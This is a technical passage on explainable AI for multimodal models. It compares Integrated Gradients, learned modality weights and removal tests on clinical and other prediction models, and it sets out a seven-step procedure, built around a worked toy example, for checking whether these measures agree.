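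In *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024) predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes and time series such as blood pressure. When they zeroed the five time points that IG ranked highest, the AUROC fell by 0.166. Zeroing five random time points lowered it by 0.104, so most of the drop did not depend on IG's choice. The zeros may have disrupted the model wherever they appeared, or useful information may have been spread across the whole series. The difference of 0.062 is better evidence for IG than the full 0.166, although the random test does not perfectly control for how unusual the altered input is.

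One response is to repeat the test with several substitutes. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) predicted survival from tissue slides and gene activity. For one network, interaction made up 3.03% of the total effect when they replaced missing embeddings with averages, 3.51% when they shuffled embeddings between patients and 12.13% when they used zeros. They attribute the 12.13% figure to unrealistic inputs.

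That is plausible, but the choice of substitute also changes what the test measures, so results can differ even when the model behaves sensibly and neither result is an artefact. For F = a·b at (2, 3), replacing both inputs with zeros changes the output by 6, all of which is interaction. Replacing them with 1.5 and 2.5 changes the output by 2.25, of which only (2 − 1.5)(3 − 2.5) = 0.25, or 11%, is interaction.

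In *BASED-XAI* (2022), replacing features with values as far as possible from the originals sometimes pushed performance below the minimum expected of the model, which means the substitutes were misleading the model as well as removing information. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that setting feature maps inside image networks to zero did less damage than setting them to their average, so zero is not always the harshest substitute.

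Averages and shuffled values keep the input closer to normal, but they remove only what varies between examples and preserve what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains for components inside a network. This suits a question about why one patient's prediction differs from another's. Shuffling also adds new evidence, because another patient's X-ray may show pneumonia, so an analyst has to average over many replacement patients, which multiplies the computation. If the substitutes give different results, no general rule determines which to believe.

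Another reply is to use realistic replacements, either by drawing the missing modality from values that are likely given the rest of the record or by editing it with a generative model, as CMA does. Schaumlöffel and colleagues erased objects from photographs and filled the gaps with matching background, then kept only images in which the models stopped reporting the object. That selection guards against a model guessing the object from its surroundings.

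The drawback is that a replacement that fits the rest of the record can restore the information the analyst wanted to remove. If the notes mention fluid around the lungs, a realistic replacement X-ray will probably show fluid too. The prediction then stays the same even if the model relies heavily on the X-ray. The test also depends on a second model, whose errors can change the result.

Developers can instead remove modalities at random during training. The training data then includes blank inputs, which makes a later removal test easier to interpret. Two of Kamalov's five strategies work this way. But this training changes the model by discouraging dependence on any one modality, so the result does not describe a model that a hospital already uses. Training with only one modality blank at a time also doesn't prepare the model for every combination of blanks.

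The last option is to retrain a model without the modality, so that it is never tested on inputs unlike its training data. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Multi-Contrast 3D MRI Selection Strategy* (2026) compared 11 models that outline brain tumours from different combinations of MRI sequences. The best pair, contrast-enhanced T1 and FLAIR, retained 98.5% of the four-sequence model's average Dice score. The other two sequences therefore added little information, but the four-sequence model might still use them. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because five modalities have 31 non-empty combinations, and ten random starts for each would require 310 training runs.

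### Removing modalities that can replace each other

Unfamiliar inputs usually make reliance look too large, while modalities that carry the same information make it look too small, as in the "or" function. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* contains a real example of such overlap, although both inputs come from one image. InternVL-3.5 receives a small version of the whole picture and a set of detailed tiles. Removing the object from the small version lowered classification accuracy by 9.5 points, and removing the object from the tiles lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Removing it from both lowered accuracy by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the separate drops.

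The small drops from removing each version separately fit redundancy better than synergy, at least for classification, meaning that each version can largely replace the other. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the result as synergy, but if the model had needed both versions together, removing either one should have caused most of the loss in performance.

Removing one modality at a time becomes especially misleading when an analyst converts the results into shares. *Probing and Inducing Clinical Modality Grounding in Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2026) sets one MRI sequence to zero at a time and divides each loss of accuracy by the sum of the losses. If removing two overlapping sequences separately lowers accuracy by 0.2 and 0.1 points, their shares are 67% and 33%. The 0.1-point difference may be noise, but the shares make it look like a clear ranking.

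The same thing can happen within a modality. If two patches of an X-ray each show enough to identify an enlarged heart, covering only one of them leaves the output unchanged. The method of Gapp and colleagues would assign no contribution to either patch, even if covering the whole image would reverse the prediction. Larger patches reduce this risk. Gapp and colleagues covered an eighth of the scan at a time for the head and neck model, whose output appeared not to depend on its scans. Redundancy between patches is therefore a less likely explanation for that result, but still a possible one.

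The remedy is to remove features or modalities together. Kim and colleagues searched for pairs of features from different modalities in which either feature alone was nearly enough for the prediction, and masked both. On the film dataset, this lowered the F1 score from 0.679 to 0.593, while masking random pairs of similarly important features lowered it to 0.614. The extra loss was smaller on the other two datasets. There are too many pairs to test them all, so the researchers considered only the highest-ranked features and estimated the effects from a few random contexts.

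For whole modalities, the Shapley value already covers every combination, but removing more of them makes the input less like the training data. A hospital model that has always received five modalities may handle one blank reasonably well, but the Shapley value also includes its output with four blanks. The choice of substitute therefore often matters most in the combinations that reveal redundancy.

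## A procedure for testing agreement

IG shares, learned weights and removal tests have different weaknesses. Comparing only two of them doesn't show whether agreement is meaningful, or which measure is wrong when they disagree. A better test applies all three to the same trained model, in seven steps. It requires access to the model's code and gradients, and data from outside the training set.

A small artificial model can serve as an example:

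$$F = 0.2\,t + 0.5\,i + 0.3\,ts$$

Here t, i and s are single numbers that stand for a text, an image and a sensor reading. The model's text, image and sensor branches have learned weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The text branch outputs t and the image branch outputs i. The sensor branch outputs t·s because it also takes the text as input, as a branch might after cross-attention. For a patient with t = 4, i = 1 and s = 1, the prediction is 0.8 + 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.5. The baseline sets every input to zero and gives an output of 0.

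### Step 1: Find where the weight acts

The analyst traces the weight through the code to the prediction. If the weight multiplies a branch's output and the prediction is the sum of these products, each branch's contribution is its weight times its output. *Multimodal integration of radiology, pathology and genomics for prediction of response* (Vanguri, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of this kind, which uses CT scans, tissue slides and genetic data to predict whether patients with advanced lung cancer will respond to immunotherapy. Each modality has its own risk score and attention weight, and the overall score is the weighted sum.

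IG measures change from a baseline, so the contribution should too:

$$c_m = w_m(x)\,h_m(x) - w_m(x')\,h_m(x')$$

Here w_m is the weight, h_m is the branch output, x is the patient's input and x′ is the baseline. In an additive model these contributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the same total that IG distributes among the input features. The subtraction also removes any constant part of a branch's output from its contribution.

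In the example, the weights give text a 20% share, the image 50% and the sensor 30%. Their contributions are 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2, or 32%, 20% and 48% of the total. The image ranks first by weight but last by contribution because its branch has a smaller output than the others.

If more layers follow the weighted branches, multiplication alone doesn't give the contribution. Applying IG to the weighted outputs can account for those layers, but that result isn't an independent check on IG. The best evidence about the weight then comes from changing it, in step 4.

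Some weights act only during training, so they have no contribution to calculate. *MOSAIC* (Chowdhury, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to classify everyday Japanese conversations in four ways, such as by place and activity, from video, audio and text. Each modality has its own part of the network. Relevance weights control how strongly each task affects each part during training, but they don't scale any signal when the trained network makes a prediction. *MOSAIC* calculates these weights from modality Shapley values, which it measures by removing modalities during training. A later removal test would therefore probably match the weights by design.

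### Step 2: Fix the settings and check the sum

Before looking at any results, the analyst chooses the output to explain, the layer, a baseline for each modality and a pooling rule. These choices can change the ranking of modalities, so someone who tries enough combinations will probably find one that matches the weights. With three modalities, a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching the ranking by weight. If ten combinations gave independent random rankings, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. Rankings from real combinations are not independent, but trying many of them can still produce a match by chance.

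The analyst should apply IG to the inputs, or at least to embeddings that each come from one modality, rather than to the branch outputs. In the example, IG on the three branch outputs gives 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2, which are exactly the contributions from step 1, but this match follows from arithmetic and would occur with any weights, learned or random. IG on the inputs gives the text 1.4, which is 0.8 from its own branch plus half of the 1.2 from the sensor branch. The image gets 0.5 and the sensor gets 0.6. The shares are therefore 56% for the text, 20% for the image and 24% for the sensor.

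The signed sum is the best default for pooling, though some tools use absolute values. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) sums absolute scores over the map to show which variables a weather model uses.

The analyst then checks completeness:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\left|\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i - \bigl(F(x)-F(x')\bigr)\right|}{\left|F(x)-F(x')\right|}$$

With 20 steps, each using the gradient at its endpoint, the example's scores add up to 2.56 instead of 2.5, an error of 2.4%. With 200 steps, the error is 0.24%.

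Real networks can need many more steps. Xu, Liu and Liang (2026), in *RiVaT-Fuse*, studied a model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs and patient data. They applied IG to the photographs with 256 gradient evaluations for eight patients and three outputs each, and all 24 relative errors were below 2.6%. With only 32 evaluations for another 24 patients, 24 of the 72 errors exceeded 10%. They also report the absolute error, because the relative error can be large when the prediction is close to the baseline's. Xu and colleagues note that a small error doesn't show that the individual scores have settled, so the analyst should also double the number of steps and see whether the modality shares change.

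### Step 3: Remove modalities from the same model

The third measure is reliance, which the analyst measures by removing a modality's input and putting a substitute in its place, using the same trained model that supplied the weights and IG scores. Retraining a model without the modality would test the data rather than the original model's reliance. The removal test should use the same output as IG and, at first, the same baselines, so that any difference between the two results doesn't come from the settings. Repeating the test with other substitutes shows how much the result depends on them.

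When there are only a few modalities, the analyst can test every combination. Chowdhury and colleagues do this by setting a modality's part of the network to zero. With three modalities, this takes eight passes through the validation data, and the same passes cover all four tasks. The analyst should zero the modality before any cross-attention, because after that another modality's part of the network may hold a copy of its information.

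In the example, removing the text lowers the output by 2.0, removing the image by 0.5 and removing the sensor by 1.2. These losses add up to 3.7 instead of 2.5, because the product t·s disappears in two of the three tests.

| Share of the total | Text | Image | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Weight times branch output | 32% | 20% | 48% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 20% | 24% |
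| Leave-one-out | 54% | 14% | 32% |

The modality Shapley values equal the IG scores here because both methods split a simple product evenly. In a real model they can differ, so the analyst should report the leave-one-out losses and the Shapley values separately.

### Step 4: Change the weight itself

Removing an input shows whether the modality matters, but not whether its weight does. To test the weight, the analyst changes it in the trained model and leaves the data alone. Vanguri and colleagues multiplied one modality's attention weight by a number m and rescaled all the weights so that they still added up to 1:

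$$a_k' = \frac{m\,a_k}{1+(m-1)\,a_k}, \qquad a_i' = \frac{a_i}{1+(m-1)\,a_k}\quad (i \neq k)$$

They varied m from 0.01, where the model almost ignores the modality, to 100, where it uses almost nothing else, and recalculated the model's performance at each value. If the modality's attention weight starts at 0.5, m = 10 raises it to 0.91 and multiplies the other weights by 0.18, while m = 0.01 lowers it to 0.01 and roughly doubles the others.

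The full model had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for a plain average of separate models. Performance fell as any single modality came to dominate. Nearly removing the texture of lung lesions or the genetic alterations reduced the AUC most. After four months, the cancer had progressed in 79% of patients in the highest quarter of predicted risk and 21% of those in the lowest, a ratio of 3.8. The ratio fell to 3.2 without the lesion texture and to 2.3 without the genetic alterations.

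Nearly removing a pathologist's score for the protein PD-L1 had little effect, even though this score had an AUC of 0.73 by itself, higher than the scans or the genetic data alone. One possible reason is that other modalities carry some of the same information. Another follows from the rescaling. As m approaches 0, the overall score S changes by

$$\frac{a_k\,(S - r_k)}{1-a_k}$$

where r_k is the modality's own risk score. If r_k happens to equal S, the change is zero however large the weight is. The scan measures how far a modality pulls the score away from what the others would give, and a modality that agrees with the others doesn't pull it anywhere.

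The artificial model shows how misleading this can be for a single patient.

| Output (originally 2.5) | Text | Image | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch weight multiplied by 0.01, weights rescaled | 2.13 | 3.97 | 1.87 |
| Branch weight set to 0, no rescaling | 1.70 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Input set to 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.30 |

Cutting the image's weight raises the output to 3.97, because rescaling passes the weight to branches with larger outputs. Without rescaling, the output falls to 2.00, the same as when the image is removed. For the text, the test understates reliance even without rescaling. Cutting the text's weight lowers the output to 1.70, but removing the text lowers it to 0.50 because the sensor branch also needs the text. An analyst should therefore run the test both with and without rescaling. A model whose weights have always added up to 1 may behave oddly without rescaling if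 more layers follow.

Weights can also appear in several places in a calculation. In the model of Xu and colleagues, each modality has a matrix of weights that enters the fusion equation twice. When they replaced the image matrix in both places with one that kept only its diagonal, macro-F1, a measure of accuracy for grading the disease, fell from 0.574 to 0.539. Replacing only the matrix for patient data had much smaller and mixed effects.

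The result can also depend on which output is measured. Xu and colleagues added heavy noise to the photographs and compared two versions of the trained model. One updated the internal signals that control its weights, and the other kept the signals from the clean photographs. Updating the signals improved agreement with the true disease grade from 0.334 to 0.363 but lowered the AUROC for swelling of the retina from 0.704 to 0.656.

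When a gate computes new weights for each patient, the analyst can also replace them with their average, as Shu and colleagues did for prostate scans. For weights on the training loss, the only useful intervention is to retrain with equal weights. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained without their relevance weights, average macro-F1 fell from 0.657 to 0.601, with one training run per version. The weights probably helped the network learn, but that doesn't mean they measure what the network relies on.

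### Step 5: Compare with untrained networks and shuffled weights

Some agreement may come from the architecture or the data format rather than from what the model learned. Repeating the test on a network with random parameters can reveal this.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this type of test for image attributions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, either layer by layer from the top or all at once, and checked whether the attribution map changed. They also trained networks to memorise randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from normally trained networks. A method whose map stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp images, failed. IG gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the ranking of pixels by absolute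 score stayed similar, but the correlation between signed scores dropped to zero almost immediately.

Two of IG's developers, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), had already answered an earlier version of the work in *A Note about*. They pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero in every network. Once the analyst takes absolute values, they tie for last place in both rankings and raise the correlation. Among the remaining pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Even that remaining correlation doesn't mean that IG was insensitive to the parameters, because IG multiplies every gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, and two sets of random gradients multiplied by the same picture had a correlation of 0.42.

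Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later argued that the test's outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains only a digit, a good map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a map for a random network may highlight it too. They created pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pairs because it highlighted the correct photograph in the trained network and both photographs in the random one.

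In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found two further problems with the randomisation test. Maps of pure noise score very well because they correlate with nothing. And if only the top layers are random, the lower layers still discard whatever they discarded before, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Guided Backpropagation did worse than IG on randomisation but clearly better when the researchers covered parts of the image. They conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) accordingly treats it as a complementary check, and Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient.

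The test is still worth running for modality shares, with all parameters randomized and several random initializations. *GeoXplain* (2026) did this for a weather model with five initializations, and IG's maps became almost uniform. Modality shares need their own check because a random network can give one modality a large share, for example if it has many more features.

Jain and colleagues measured this effect in their household robots, using five random starts for each of four networks. In MOCA, the robot's previous action had most of the attribution before training, and language had a slight lead afterwards. In ET, the previous action and the camera image had most of the attribution before training, and the image had a strong lead afterwards. They interpret the shares before training as a bias of the architecture, and the change in shares after training as a bias introduced by the data.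 The untrained shares are a better reference point than assuming that an unbiased network would divide attribution equally. But an analyst can't simply subtract them from the trained shares, because training changes the parameters that produced the original shares. In a third network, HiTUT, the shares were fairly balanced both before and after training, but its reliance may still have changed.

The analyst should also calculate the agreement between IG and the modality weights in the untrained networks. Because a gate's value affects both measures, they can correlate even before training. Only agreement beyond that level can reflect what the model learned.

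If the weights vary between patients, the analyst can then pair each patient's IG shares with another patient's weights. If the average rank correlation is 0.60 with the correct pairs and 0.58 with shuffled pairs, nearly all the agreement comes from a ranking shared by all patients. The weights may still rank the modalities correctly on average, but they give little information about individual patients.

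### Step 6: Report rankings and distances

Kendall's correlation compares only the order of the modalities, so the analyst should also report the distance between the shares:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m |p_m - q_m|$$

Here p_m and q_m are modality m's shares according to the two measures. If all shares are positive, D is the fraction of the total that would have to move between modalities to make the two lists equal. If some contributions are negative, the analyst should compare the contributions themselves instead of turning them into shares.

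| Comparison in the example | Kendall correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights and IG | −1 | 36 points |
| Weight times output and IG | 0.33 | 24 points |
| Weight times output and leave-one-out | 0.33 | 22 points |
| IG and leave-one-out | 1 | 8 points |

The weights rank the modalities in the opposite order to IG. Multiplying the weights by the branch outputs raises the correlation to 0.33, so much of the disagreement came from differences in scale. The rest arises because the third branch, labelled "sensor", also takes text as input. The second row of step 3's table assigns all of this branch's contribution of 1.2 to the sensor, while IG attributes half of it to the text. Moving that half to the text changes the contributions to 1.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which match IG exactly.

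Cosine similarity, another common measure, is a poor choice because shares are usually all positive, so it can be high even when they disagree. Shares of 40%, 35% and 25% have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with shares of 25%, 35% and 40%, although the order is reversed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found the same problem with attribution maps. After an image network was fully randomised, the map from its built-in explanation method still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the overlap between their top 10% of patches had fallen to 0.109, about the level expected by chance.

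With two modalities, two rankings match by chance half the time. Testing a thousand patients doesn't necessarily make a match more convincing, because if IG ranks text first for every patient and the weights are fixed, a thousand matches are no stronger evidence than one. The distance between the IG shares and the weights is more informative. So is the correlation across patients between text's IG share and its weight, if the weight varies.

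Rankings also change easily when the shares are close together. Lucatelli and colleagues examined a weather forecast in which one input dominated the attribution for temperature, but the shares for rainfall were fairly even. A small change in settings could reorder the rainfall inputs without changing any share by much.

The analyst should calculate both statistics for each patient before averaging. Suppose IG gives the text 80% for one patient and 20% for another, while the learned weights give it 20% and 80%. Both average 50%, but the distance between them is 60 points for each patient.

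The calculations also need to be repeated on networks trained from different random starts, with the spread reported as well as the average. If IG shares from two equally sensible baselines correlate only weakly with each other, a weak correlation with the weights isn't evidence against the weights. Attributions can also be stable for a whole dataset but unstable for a single image. In the eye-disease study, Xu and colleagues used a Shapley-based method to rank the patient data twice, taking replacement values from a different group of patients each time. The two overall rankings had a correlation of 0.89. But when they split a similar calculation for image regions into two halves, the median correlation between the halves was only 0.44 for disease grade.

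### Step 7: Run the test on a control model

Finally, the analyst trains the same architecture on data for which the correct answer is known, then repeats the earlier steps. Each modality should have its own control, so that a method that always favors the same modality fails at least one of them. Further controls should include two modalities that carry the same information and two that are useful only together, because removal tests, IG and weights are most likely to differ in these cases.

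The standard for success should also be set in advance. *AllotNet* (2026) uses a synthetic population with known weights for seven criteria to test whether a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid recovers those weights. Before training, it set two requirements for the model's own weights: a rank correlation of at least 0.85 with the known weights, and the same top three criteria. This is a stronger test than correlation with another uncertain measure, because the correct weights are known.

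A failed control is strong evidence against using the measure on that architecture, but a successful one is weaker evidence in its favour because real records have overlaps and gaps that the control data may lack.

The likely explanation for a mismatch depends on which measures agree. In the table, "contribution" is the weight times the branch output from step 1, and "removal" is the effect of removing the input.

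| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, IG and removal all agree | The measures may be right, or the settings may favour the same modality in all three | Run the control models and use other substitutes |
| Contribution and IG agree, removal differs | IG at the branch outputs repeats the contribution, or modalities can replace each other | Apply IG to the inputs and remove modalities together |
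| IG and removal agree, learned weight differs | Branch outputs differ in size | Compare the contribution instead of the weight |
| IG and removal agree, contribution still differs | A branch carries information from several modalities, or later layers change its effect | Remove each input and record how every branch output changes |
| Contribution and removal agree, IG differs | The baseline, path or pooling rule distorts IG | Check completeness, change the baseline and plot gradients along the path |
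| All three differ | Strong interactions or unfamiliar inputs | Calculate modality Shapley values and interactions with two substitutes |
| Removing the input matters, changing its weight does not | The information reaches the output through another branch, or rescaling hides the effect | Repeat without rescaling and trace the other branches |
| Changing the weight matters, removing the input does not | The branch outputs a constant or carries another modality | Blank the input and see whether the branch output changes |
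| Averages agree, individual patients do not | The weights reflect a general ranking only | Shuffle the weights between patients |
| Untrained networks agree as well as trained ones | The architecture produces the match | Test the trained model by removal and by changing the weight |
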